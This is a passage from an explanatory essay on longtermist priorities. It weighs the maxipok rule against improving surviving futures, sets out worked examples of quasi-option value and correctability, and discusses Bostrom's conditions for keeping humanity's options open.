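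Agreement is more likely among people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, because sharing evidence and arguments may bring their views closer together. But the dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid arguments that could change their mind. For convergence to support Dichotomy, almost every surviving society would have to discover what is valuable and then act on it, which MacAskill and Assadi have good reason to find implausible.

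### A ceiling on value

Value might instead have an upper limit, low enough for most surviving societies to come close to it. Forethought examines a version in which an outcome's value depends only on total wellbeing, always rising with it but never passing a fixed limit. This fits the intuition that a future like the Earthly Utopia is already OK. It also prevents tiny chances of ever larger rewards from dominating every decision.

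The limit has to be in the right range. If it is too high, many surviving societies will fall far short of it. If it is so low that the world is already close to it, humanity's long future can add little.

It also matters whose wellbeing goes into the total. If everyone in the universe counts, then what we should do today may depend on how well life went for ancient societies or how it is going for aliens. Their combined wellbeing may also be so large that humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises in an almost straight line, so the limit would have little effect on our choices about gains. Applying the limit to the difference humanity makes avoids this problem, but Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) points out that this violates stochastic dominance, the principle that we should prefer an option if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching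 each level of goodness and a better chance of reaching some.

Suffering causes a more serious difficulty. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the whole solar system supports beings who live very long lives in agony. Suppose a new technology would end civilisation painlessly before this begins, with probability p, but would otherwise make the population of sufferers ten times larger. If ten times as much agony is ten times as bad, the technology is the better option when

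(1 − p) × 10 < 1,

so p has to exceed 90 per cent. (Their paper gives the condition as p below 10 per cent, which is the right condition for 1 − p.) They find it fairly plausible that badness grows in this way. If so, goodness has a ceiling but badness has no floor.

A ceiling on how good the future can be, with no matching limit on how bad it can be, would undermine the case for survival itself. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If a utopia around one star almost reaches the ceiling, a future that used all of them to create suffering would be around 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. If the chance of that future were even slightly greater than one in 10²², humanity's survival would have a negative expected value. One reply is that people would not go on living in such misery if they could end their lives. But animals, and digital minds under someone else's control,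 might be unable to end theirs.

Putting a lower limit on value does not solve the problem. Suppose good and bad things have separate limits of equal size, and a utopia around one star gets halfway to the upper limit. One star system of suffering would then get halfway to the lower limit, so a civilisation spread across 10²² stars could lose half of the achievable value by misusing just one. We could avoid this by adding up everything good and bad before applying the limits. But then enough happy galaxies could cancel out a million galaxies of suffering, and adding one more happy solar system would raise the total from zero to near the best possible. Forethought also finds this strange, and concludes that few plausible views make a near-best future easy to reach.

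### The gap between the best and the rest

Another defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may produce so much more value than other likely uses that any future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. This defence doesn't assume convergence or a ceiling. Forethought calls the best product "valorium". If only pleasure matters, for example, valorium might be the computer hardware that creates the most pleasure per unit of energy. In its precise form, the claim requires the other positive uses of resources to be, on average, less than a thousandth as valuable as the near-best uses.

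We need to compare the best uses of matter with those that future people are likely to choose. Knowing that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless isn't enough. Almost no arrangement is a working car, but General Motors makes cars reliably because it is trying to.

Evidence from human experience is mixed on whether some experiences are vastly better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. That would limit the differences within one kind of experience, but not necessarily between kinds. For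 example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

Another clue comes from choosing between two imagined ten-year periods. In the first, every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life. In the second, you have three days of the best possible experience and a neutral existence for the rest. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option is treating the best possible experience as less than about 1,200 times as good as their own best. MacAskill and Assadi think the first option is intuitively better, or at least that the answer is unclear. But we may be unable to imagine the best experiences. There was also more evolutionary pressure for us to feel terrible pain than equally intense joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes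 but can rarely gain as much so quickly.

They remain agnostic, which seems right on this evidence. But even if the gap is as large as the defence requires, it supports maxipok only by changing what counts as a catastrophe. A future worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible one is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a peaceful, happy civilisation that never made valorium would count as a catastrophe. Preventing extinction would then be only a small part of avoiding catastrophe, which would also require persuading future people to use their resources in one very specific way.

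### Divided resources and uncertain theories

MacAskill and Assadi raise two further objections that apply however we defend Dichotomy. The first is that different groups may control different parts of space. If one group produces valorium and the others produce almost nothing of value, the value of the future depends on that group's share of the resources, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Increasing its share from 10 to 11 per cent would make the future a tenth better without preventing any catastrophe. Individuals could also divide their own wealth between good and worthless uses.

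If a few large blocs divide up space, the result could fall almost anywhere in the range. If millions of small, independent groups do, their good and bad choices might average out, leaving most surviving futures with a similar value. That would strengthen the case for concentrating on survival. But common rules, such as those on who may claim a star system or what rights digital minds have, could still raise or lower the average across all the groups.

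The second objection is that we don't know which theory is right. If we average a distribution with two sharp peaks and one that is spread out, the outcomes in the middle get some probability. Someone 80 per cent confident in Dichotomy should therefore give a trajectory change a fifth of the value it would have if Dichotomy were false, though the best work on existential risk might still be worth more.

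A defender could answer that the stakes are higher if Dichotomy is true, so we should act as though it is. Some ways of comparing moral theories give extra weight to a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest. But the same reasoning gives even more weight to a theory on which the best use is a hundred thousand times better, and so on. If each step multiplies the value by a hundred but divides the theory's probability by less than a hundred, each new theory adds more expected value than the one before, and the total has no limit. Forethought concludes that these methods give too much weight to extreme theories.

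### Do smaller changes last?

Maxipok might be right even if Dichotomy is false. Extinction is permanent, but the effects of wars, dictatorships and moral movements may fade over thousands of years, a view MacAskill and Assadi call persistence scepticism. A *Summary* of David Thorstad's *The Scope of Longtermism* gives this view some support. Researchers have established few examples of very long-lasting effects, and some of these have other explanations. The events also tended to have large short-term effects. Thorstad adds that if nobody can predict whether an act's distant effects will be good or bad, the possible benefits and harms cancel out in expectation.

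If persistence scepticism is true, though, it supports a narrower rule than maxipok, which is to maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. An AI system that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation, which would count as one of human origin. The sceptic therefore has no long-term reason to prevent this unless they can judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. Forethought argues that someone who makes that judgement cannot simply refuse to compare futures under different human powers. A sceptic could reply that human civilisations would resemble each other much more than they would resemble one run by AI, but they would need to defend that claim too.

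History may also be a poor guide to what can last. MacAskill compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Rulers have always died, and none could fully control what their successors valued. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people in most kinds of intellectual work, might remove those limits. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of the police and the army. The government could store copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals.

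Space settlement could also make early decisions permanent. If the distances between stars make settled systems easy to defend, the first group to claim one could keep it. Shorter-lived events could then matter a great deal. A dictator might use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and use AGI developed in that time to stay in power indefinitely.

Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. These figures are personal judgements, and the mechanisms for lock-in might fail. An AGI that kept learning could come to interpret its constitution differently, and even rare random actions might eventually free a society from its rules. Still, ignoring trajectory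 changes requires great confidence that they won't last. An improvement with a 10 per cent chance of lasting as long as civilisation has at least a tenth of the expected long-run value it would have if it were certain to last.

### How good is survival likely to be?

How much each kind of work could gain depends on K, the value of the future that survivors can expect. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) put the chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expected a surviving future to achieve less than 10 per cent of the best feasible future's value. "Surviving" here means avoiding any catastrophe that leaves a future worth almost nothing.

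If we take the 80 per cent chance of survival and the 10 per cent value of survival as exact, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of survival from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as guaranteeing survival, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10 per cent.

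If S is the chance of survival and F is the expected value given survival, the ratio of the two possible gains is S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S). It is very sensitive to the estimates:

| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Gain from perfecting surviving futures ÷ gain from guaranteeing survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

MacAskill cites a survey of AI researchers and two forecasting projects for the survival figure. The 10 per cent figure rests on philosophical argument. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that a rich, free and contented society could lose most of the achievable value through one mistake that hardly anyone notices. It might treat conscious digital minds as property, or confine itself to one solar system, as the Earthly Utopia does. Many past societies accepted slavery without seeing it as a moral catastrophe.

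The same holds in a simple model where the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, while only one in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more. An average future therefore has less than 7 per cent of the value of an exceptionally good one. The review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that with hundreds of factors, the average could be 10⁻²⁰ of the best. Improving surviving futures would then probably matter more than ensuring survival, even if improvement were almost impossible.

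That result depends on the factors being independent. A society that reasons well about one moral question will probably do better on others. If all five factors always had the same value, the average product would be one sixth, more than five times as high as in the original model. The low estimate also assumes that future people won't deliberately seek the best outcomes and succeed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that a small target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

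In this work, a future that scores 10 per cent is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would refuse to exchange a wonderful world for such a gamble even at much better odds, and they should score that world above 10 per cent. Even a future that scores low because it achieves a tiny fraction of what is possible could be far better than the world today, according to a contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*.

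There is also a reason to think that the formula overstates the benefit of preventing catastrophe. It multiplies the increase in survival by Kb, the average value of surviving futures. But a world that needs saving may be badly run in other ways. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a surviving future worth 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. The average value is 10 per cent. If we learn that our work has prevented a catastrophe, however, the chance that we live in the badly run world is 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02), or 95 per cent. The future we have saved is then worth only

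0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

The correlation might also run the other way. If a given amount of computing power can produce much more capable AI than we expect, an AI takeover may be more likely, but a good future could also be more valuable. Forethought thinks this effect is probably weaker, though it calls the question debatable.

None of these calculations measures how much a year's work or a million dollars could achieve. Forethought estimates that improving the futures in which we survive is 10 to 100 times more neglected than securing survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these differences roughly cancel. It also estimates that improving those futures is around 100 times larger in scale. Taken literally, these figures would make it about 100 times as high a priority as securing survival, but Forethought claims only that the two priorities are at least comparable.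 It says that if its case fails, it probably fails on tractability.

That caution is sensible. A single foundation can buy protective equipment for a pandemic, but rules for distant star systems or the rights of AI systems would need wide political support. It is also easier to rally people around survival. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, reducing the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points would be worth more than $1 trillion to Americans. People who already want protection are easier to persuade, though they may start paying for it without help from altruists, which makes the work less neglected.

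### Why maxipok may still be a good rule

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to MacAskill and Assadi that maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be true or false. He thinks we should ask how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics that the same people could realistically use. He uses "strong maxipok" for the claim that almost everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. He has argued against that claim, even while roughly accepting Dichotomy, because other heuristics may work better.

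MacAskill and Assadi argue that some of the best acts may do little to reduce existential risk, but people still have to find those acts. Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi suggest alternatives to maxipok without showing that people who pursued them would do better, in expectation, than people who followed maxipok. Forethought proposes working instead on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. This includes opportunities that maxipok would miss, but such changes may be even harder to estimate than changes in existential risk.

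Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suspects that most lock-ins with predictable, harmful long-term effects would make the future less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been without them. Such a lock-in would be an existential catastrophe, so preventing it already falls under maxipok. He allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

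Part of this disagreement is about which losses count as catastrophes. Suppose a lock-in reduces the expected value of the future from 10 per cent of the best feasible to 0.5 per cent. It destroys 95 per cent of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition, even with her stricter threshold. But 0.5 per cent is above the 0.1 per cent limit in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, so by that measure humanity has survived and the lock-in has only made the future less valuable. Both sides could support the same work to prevent it. They still disagree about milder losses, like the 5 per cent in the world government case, and neither side has shown how common those are.

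Survival is also easier to agree on than any particular vision of a good future. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that could end the world, while rejecting each other's plans for the future. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant suggested that this broader support makes work on extinction more tractable and work on changing values more neglected. MacAskill agreed, but thought that neglectedness mattered more. But agreement about survival may not extend to everything maxipok covers, because people who all oppose extinction can still disagree about whether a stable world government or a civilisation of machines would be a catastrophe.

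### The 2025 debate

The symposium was part of *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held on 17–23 March 2025 by the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Users voted on whether it is better, on the margin, to reduce the chance of "our extinction" or to increase the value of futures where we survive. A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If AI killed every human but continued its own civilisation, that would not count as extinction, so most work to prevent an AI takeover fell under increasing the value of futures where we survive.

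MacAskill warned that this would confuse people, and it did. In the *Discussion Thread*, one voter deliberately ignored the footnote, while another followed it and classed almost all work on existential risk from AI as improving the future. An organiser suggested counting a takeover as extinction if the AI was not conscious or morally valuable. A participant replied that this would build a disputed moral judgement into the question. MacAskill had complained in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* that the term "existential risk" fails to separate how long civilisation lasts from how good it is while it lasts. Because of this, two people in the debate could vote on opposite sides and still want to fund the same project.

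Many who favoured preventing extinction cited its tractability. Some doubted that anyone could predict the effects of political or moral change even 20 years ahead. One voter noted that visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago often look bad now, and worried that the same would happen to today's. Another feared that the alternative was a contest for control, because if utilitarians captured 5 per cent more of the universe, everyone else would have 5 per cent less.

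On the other side, many voters were not convinced that survival would be good. They pointed to factory farming and the possibility of suffering digital minds, and some concluded that reducing extinction risk could do more harm than good. If Kb is negative, the formula gives the same result, because a higher chance of survival lowers expected value. Others thought total extinction so unlikely this century that there was little risk to reduce.

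Several participants questioned the choice between reducing the risk of catastrophe and improving the future that follows. Promoting democracy might do both, and one contributor thought such mixed-purpose work had more leverage than work aimed only at making the future better. The participants chose to join an online debate, so their views can't settle how tractable either kind of work is.

One voter proposed securing survival now and improving the future later. Some dangerous technologies may be most likely to cause extinction soon after people invent them, and if humanity survives that period, it will have more time to work on everything else. The same voter saw a problem with this plan because the arrival of superintelligent AI might be both the most dangerous period for survival and the time when people settle the values that shape everything afterwards.

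## What does it mean to keep options open, and what is that worth?

A plan to secure survival now and improve the future later leaves some choices to people who will know more. Economists worked out the value of this kind of delay in the 1970s, while studying whether to build on wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a planner who can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, but a planner who preserves the land can still develop it in the second period, after learning more about its value. The reversible choice is therefore worth more than a plain comparison of expected values shows, because that comparison leaves out what the planner could do with the new information. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

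### What waiting is worth

Suppose an irreversible act will turn out to be worth either 100 or −60, with equal chances, while holding back is worth 10 either way. Someone who has to decide today compares

acting: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−60) = 20

holding back for good: 10

and acts. If reliable information is on its way, a third choice is to wait for it and act only if the news is good:

waiting: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55.

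Before subtracting any losses from delay, waiting is worth 35 more than committing now. This difference is the quasi-option value. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment.

The general rule appears in Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. If A is the value of acting and H is the value of holding back, then

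E[max(A, H)] ≥ max(E[A], E[H]).

On the left, the chooser learns both values and then picks the larger one. On the right, the chooser picks today using averages. The two sides are equal if no news could change the decision.

In *The Option Value of Life*, Burri (2019) gives three conditions for waiting to have this extra value: the chooser can postpone the act, undoing it would be costly or impossible, and relevant news will arrive before the chooser decides again. She also explains the economist Ben Bernanke's "bad news principle", which says that the advantage of waiting grows when the possible bad result gets worse, but not when the good result gets better. This is because a chooser who waits can still act on good news and avoids being stuck with a bad result. In the example, raising the good result from 100 to 200 would add 50 to the value of both acting now and waiting, so the difference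 would still be 35. Lowering the bad result from −60 to −70 would reduce the value of acting now to 15 and leave the value of waiting at 55, so the difference would grow to 40.

News is rarely fully reliable. Let q be the chance that it is right, whichever result is the true one. After good news, acting is worth 100q − 60(1 − q), or 160q − 60. After bad news, the chooser holds back and gets 10. Good and bad news are equally likely, so waiting is worth

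0.5 × (160q − 60) + 0.5 × 10 = 80q − 25.

| Chance that the news is right | Value of waiting, before the cost of delay | Highest cost of delay worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55 | 35 |
| 90% | 47 | 27 |
| 75% | 35 | 15 |
| 60% | 23 | 3 |
| 55% | 20 | 0 |

The formula stops applying when q falls below about 56 per cent, because even bad news is then too unreliable to justify cancelling the act, and waiting achieves nothing. Accepting a loss of 20 in order to wait is worthwhile if the news is 90 per cent reliable, but not if it is 75 per cent reliable. People who want to leave a decision to later generations therefore need some reason to think those generations will know substantially more about it.

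### An older "option value"

Environmental economists already used "option value" to mean something else. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) traces the term to Burton Weisbrod, who introduced it in 1964 for the extra amount that people facing uncertainty would pay to keep a good available. Suppose you have a 50 per cent chance of wanting to visit a park next year, and a visit would be worth $20 more to you than it costs. Your expected benefit is $10. If you dislike risk, you might pay $12 now to guarantee that the park stays open, and the extra $2 is Weisbrod's option value. It depends on your attitude to risk, and economists now agree that it can be negative. Quasi-option value depends on learning, so even someone who doesn't mind risk gains 35 by waiting in the earlier example. Writers on humanity's long-term future generally use "option value" to mean something close to quasi-option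 value.

A third version comes from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied when firms should make investments they can't recover. Fisher argued that their measure is formally equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's. But Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguished quasi-option value, which is the value of learning if the planner preserves the land, from Dixit and Pindyck's measure, which is the net value of preserving it. If delay costs 5 in the example, quasi-option value is 35 and Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 30.

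The OECD warns against adding quasi-option value to the value of a forest's timber and wildlife as if it were one more benefit of the forest. Quasi-option value is the gain from making the decision in a better way. If a planner has calculated that waiting is worth 55, that figure already includes quasi-option value, and adding another 35 for it would count it twice.

There is little evidence about how large the gain is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay. In both cases, researchers could say what people might learn and roughly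 when, which is much harder for decisions about the next million years.

### When learning does not favour the flexible choice

It isn't always clear which choice keeps more options open. A government that postpones cuts in greenhouse gas emissions avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming in the meantime may also be permanent. As the OECD points out, each course closes off some options, so a general preference for reversible choices isn't enough to decide between them.

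Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Graham-Tomasi mentions oil exploration, where finding out how much oil lies under a wilderness requires some development of it. Suppose that in the earlier example no news arrives unless someone tries the act on a tenth of the land, and that this trial reveals the result for the rest. If the result is good, the planner develops everything and gets 100. If it is bad, the planner loses 6 on the tenth and gets 9 from preserving the remainder. The trial is worth

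0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−6 + 9) = 51.5,

far more than either developing everything immediately or preserving everything for good. The best choice here involves a small irreversible step. But a trial is useful only if its worst result is limited to the part on trial, which isn't true of an experiment that might release a lethal pathogen.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when the planner can choose how much to develop. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked more generally whether people who expect better information will make more flexible choices now. In an all-or-nothing decision, the prospect of better information can turn someone away from an irreversible act but never towards it, because only those who hold back can use what they learn. Similarly,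 Epstein found that a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for roads will pave less at first if they expect to learn more.

With savings, by contrast, the prospect of better information can be a reason to keep either more or less. Epstein imagined someone who divides their wealth between three periods. Spending is irreversible, and before the second period the person learns something about the return on savings. They have a reason to save more, because better information will let them use the savings more effectively. They also have a reason to save less, because they can expect to manage better in future and have less need to provide for it now.

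Which reason is stronger depends on α, a measure of how quickly extra spending loses its value as a person spends more. Better information increases saving if α is below 1 and reduces it if α is above 1. For example, suppose money saved in the second period is equally likely to quadruple or to shrink to a quarter, while money saved in the first period keeps its value and the person weighs all periods equally. Learning the return in advance then raises first-period saving from about 72 to 74 per cent of wealth if α is one half, but lowers it from 71.1 to 70.3 per cent if α is 2.

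A firm can face the same ambiguity when it orders machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers after learning more. If workers can easily replace machines, a firm that expects better information will order fewer machines and adjust its workforce later. If they can't, it may order more, since extra workers would be of little use without machines. An early commitment can therefore create later options as well as remove them.

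A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concludes that better information favours flexibility more widely than economists had recognised. It does so whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. The effect fails when people are very reluctant to move consumption from one period to another, as in the savings example with a high α. For long-run decisions, the prospect of wiser descendants therefore doesn't imply that we should always leave them more resources or choices, because they might also need less from us. That inference is safest when the decision is all-or-nothing and people can learn without acting.

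### Counting options

Anyone who wants to maximise humanity's options needs a way to measure them. The simplest is to count them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible principles leave no alternative to counting. Call a set of available options a menu. The principles are:

1. All menus with only one option offer the same amount of freedom.
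2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

By the first principle, {a} and {b} offer equal freedom. Adding c to both keeps them equal, so {a, c} and {b, c} offer equal freedom. Repeating this step shows that all menus of two options are equal, then all menus of three, and so on. By the second principle, {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}, so by the third, {a, b, c} offers more than {a, c}. A longer menu therefore always offers more freedom than a shorter one, whatever the options are.

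Pattanaik and Xu regarded this rule as naive and presented the result as a puzzle rather than a recommendation. Under the rule, a civilisation that can choose between a thousand almost identical tyrannies has more freedom than one that can choose between tyranny and democracy. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it makes no sense to judge how free people are without considering whether they have any reason to want their options.

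### Valuing options by what people may later want

Counting leaves out the reason for keeping options open, which is that we don't yet know which of them we will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, starts from a person who chooses between menus now and will pick one option from the chosen menu later. This person never thinks a menu worse than a part of it, and may like a combined menu better than either of its parts. Kreps showed when we can describe such a person as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. In a simple version, the value of a menu M is

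V(M) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s).

Here s is a possible future taste, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is the value of option x to someone with that taste. The person finds the best option on the menu for each possible taste, then averages the values of those options, weighted by the probability of each taste.

Suppose our descendants will decide what to do with an empty planet. They are equally likely to conclude that wild landscapes matter most or that cities do. We can give the options these values:

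| Option | If wild landscapes matter most | If cities matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the planet wild | 10 | 3 |
| Build cities | 2 | 8 |

Committing to a wild planet now is worth (10 + 3) ÷ 2 = 6.5, and committing to cities is worth 5. Leaving both options open is worth (10 + 8) ÷ 2 = 9. Adding a second plan for cities, identical except for the street names, adds no value because it is never better than the first. Adding a thousand ways to poison the planet also adds no value, because nobody would choose them under either taste, although it would make the menu about five hundred times as large if we simply counted options.

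Kreps's approach tracks long-run value better than counting options does, but it is harder to estimate. Economists can infer a person's possible future tastes from their choices between menus. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* extends the theory to contingencies that the person hasn't foreseen, and shows that these choices identify an essentially unique set of possible tastes. But humanity makes few choices of this kind, and nobody has observed enough of them to estimate what our distant descendants might want.

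### Why one option fewer can be better

A bad option can make a menu worse, because real choosers make mistakes. Kreps's formula leaves this out, since it assumes the later chooser never picks a bad option. Suppose the menu for the planet also includes a device that would destroy it, leaving a value of zero. If there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody uses the device by mistake, the menu is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 instead of 9, so getting rid of the device is worth 0.9.

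The danger is far greater if many people have the device. If each of a million people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using it, the chance that nobody uses it is about 37 per cent. The menu is then worth only 3.3, about half as much as committing to a wild planet with no device.

Bostrom compares this danger to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible invention. A black ball is an invention that is easy to make and extremely harmful, with no feasible defence against it. In a large enough population, somebody will use it. He thinks nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if they had not required rare and expensive fissile material. A black ball gives each person a new option but removes almost every option that civilisation had as a whole, so someone who counts individual options would call it an increase in freedom.

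Bostrom allows that the option to end everything could be valuable in one case, where humanity decides after long and careful thought that a quick end is better than continuing to exist. He considers this fairly unlikely, and says the option might help only if people had first become wise enough not to use it by mistake. In general, an option is worth having if the chance that people will need it, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds the chance that they will misuse it, multiplied by the harm. The harm from destroying everything is so large that even a small chance of misuse will usually make the option not worth having.

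People also remove options to protect themselves from their own later choices. A person on a diet might choose a restaurant that doesn't serve dessert. A constitution that bans torture similarly removes an option that a frightened majority might later want to use. The paper on subjective state spaces allows for people who want flexibility in some situations and commitment in others.

### Correctability

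Correctability is the ability to notice a mistake and undo it. A society can have many options without it. For example, one society might be free to choose any of a hundred constitutions but unable to amend the one it picks. Another might have only two to choose from but be able to switch between them every ten years. The first society starts with more options but has none left after it chooses, so only the second can recover from a bad choice.

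Graham-Tomasi describes a measure of flexibility by the economists Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy that fits correctability better than counting does. On their definition, one position is more flexible than another if people can reach more new positions from it at any given cost. This accounts for the cost of changing course and treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A farmer who clears an ancient forest can't bring it back, but the OECD notes that a new forest might grow there and look much the same, though with a different ecology.

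The original example shows how valuable a cheap way back can be. Suppose that people who act and get the bad result can return to the position worth 10 by paying a cost k. As long as k is below 70, paying it is better than living with −60, and acting now is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (10 − k) = 55 − k/2.

If people can undo the act without loss, acting now achieves as much as waiting for perfect information and avoids the losses from delay. If k is 10, acting now is worth 50, so waiting makes sense only if the delay loses less than 5. People can therefore make a decision easier to reverse instead of postponing it, for instance by giving a new law an expiry date.

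This calculation assumes that people notice the mistake. If k is 10 but they notice only half the time, the value of acting falls from 50 to 35. If they never notice, it falls to 20, as if the act were irreversible. A free press or a good statistical office can be as important to correctability as the legal power to repeal a decision. People also need to be willing and able to use that power. In Greaves's example, a totalitarian regime with a 1 per cent chance of a successful revolt still has excellent futures open to it in principle, but very little correctability.

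Easy reversal has a drawback, because people can undo good decisions too. If there is a 20 per cent chance that they will mistake a success for a failure and reverse it, the 50 in the example falls to 40. A constitution that a simple majority can amend at any time makes both unjust laws and elections easier to abolish. The value of easy reversal depends on whether people reverse bad decisions more often than good ones.

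Some mistakes leave nobody to correct them. Bostrom argues that people can't deal with existential catastrophes reactively, by observing a failure, limiting the damage and preventing a repeat, so they have to take sufficient precautions in advance. He adds that few institutions can do this well, and that clumsy attempts could increase existential risk. Correctability is therefore a good target for mistakes that society survives, but we also need direct efforts to prevent the others.

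### Bostrom's four conditions

Bostrom's 2013 paper applies these ideas to humanity as a whole. His worry that we might choose a badly flawed future by mistake leads him to see great option value in staying able to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. He wants humanity to reach a state that meets four conditions:

1. Much greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement.
2. A much greater ability to solve problems of global coordination.
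3. Much greater technological capability and physical resources.
4. Values that have not become corrupted along the way, and have improved if possible.

Coordination and capability give people more options. Judgement helps them predict what each option would lead to, and uncorrupted values make them more likely to want the good options.

In the empty planet example, the value of leaving the choice open depends on how well our descendants choose. It was worth 9 because they were certain to choose correctly. If their judgement is no better than a coin toss, it is worth (10 + 2 + 3 + 8) ÷ 4 = 5.75, which is less than the 6.5 from committing to a wild planet today. If their values are so corrupt that they always choose the worse option, it is worth only 2.5. Leaving the choice open is better than committing to a wild planet only if they have more than about a 62 per cent chance of choosing correctly.

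Keeping options open under these conditions can require a lot of change. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can remain for a long time on the launch pad or in space, but not in between. If it burns just enough fuel to hover, it will stay up longer but eventually crash. To reach space, it has to burn fuel faster for a while. He argues that humanity should similarly look for a path that is likely to avoid existential catastrophe, even if some stages of that path are unsustainable. A permanent ban on new technology might preserve today's options for some time, but it would prevent people from meeting the third condition.

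We can't use the analogy to work out how fast to go. Engineers can calculate a rocket's best rate of fuel consumption, but Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has a comparable solution for existential risk. The conditions can also conflict. Coordination strong enough to monitor everyone in the world might stop people from using a black ball, but without safeguards it could support a permanent tyranny.

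The condition about values is the hardest to apply. If our descendants reject something we care about deeply, they might have discovered a moral truth, as people did when they turned against slavery, or they might have been subject to propaganda for generations. Bostrom wants them to be free to improve on our values, so disagreement with us can't be enough to show that theirs are corrupt. But he gives no test for telling improvement from corruption. We might instead judge how they came to their values, by asking whether people could hear opposing arguments, check the evidence and change their minds without punishment. That would make the condition easier to assess, though a fair process can still lead to the wrong answer. The option value of survival depends on how likely later generations are to choose well.

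## Is survival worth securing because later generations can choose?

Someone who doubts that humanity's future will be good can still have a reason to prevent extinction. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, later generations can study the question for centuries and choose extinction if they conclude that continuing would do more harm than good. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, finds this argument in Bostrom's 2013 paper and in MacAskill, who wrote in 2014 that a surviving humanity always has the option of letting itself go extinct later.

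The reasoning is the same as Arrow and Fisher's, with humanity in place of the wild land and extinction in place of development. Suppose later generations would stop every bad future before it did much harm. Survival would then lead either to a good future or to an outcome about as good as extinction today, so we would have little to lose. Even someone who thought a good future only 10 per cent likely should then want humanity to survive. Optimists and pessimists could work together to prevent extinction and leave their disagreement to later generations, who would know more.

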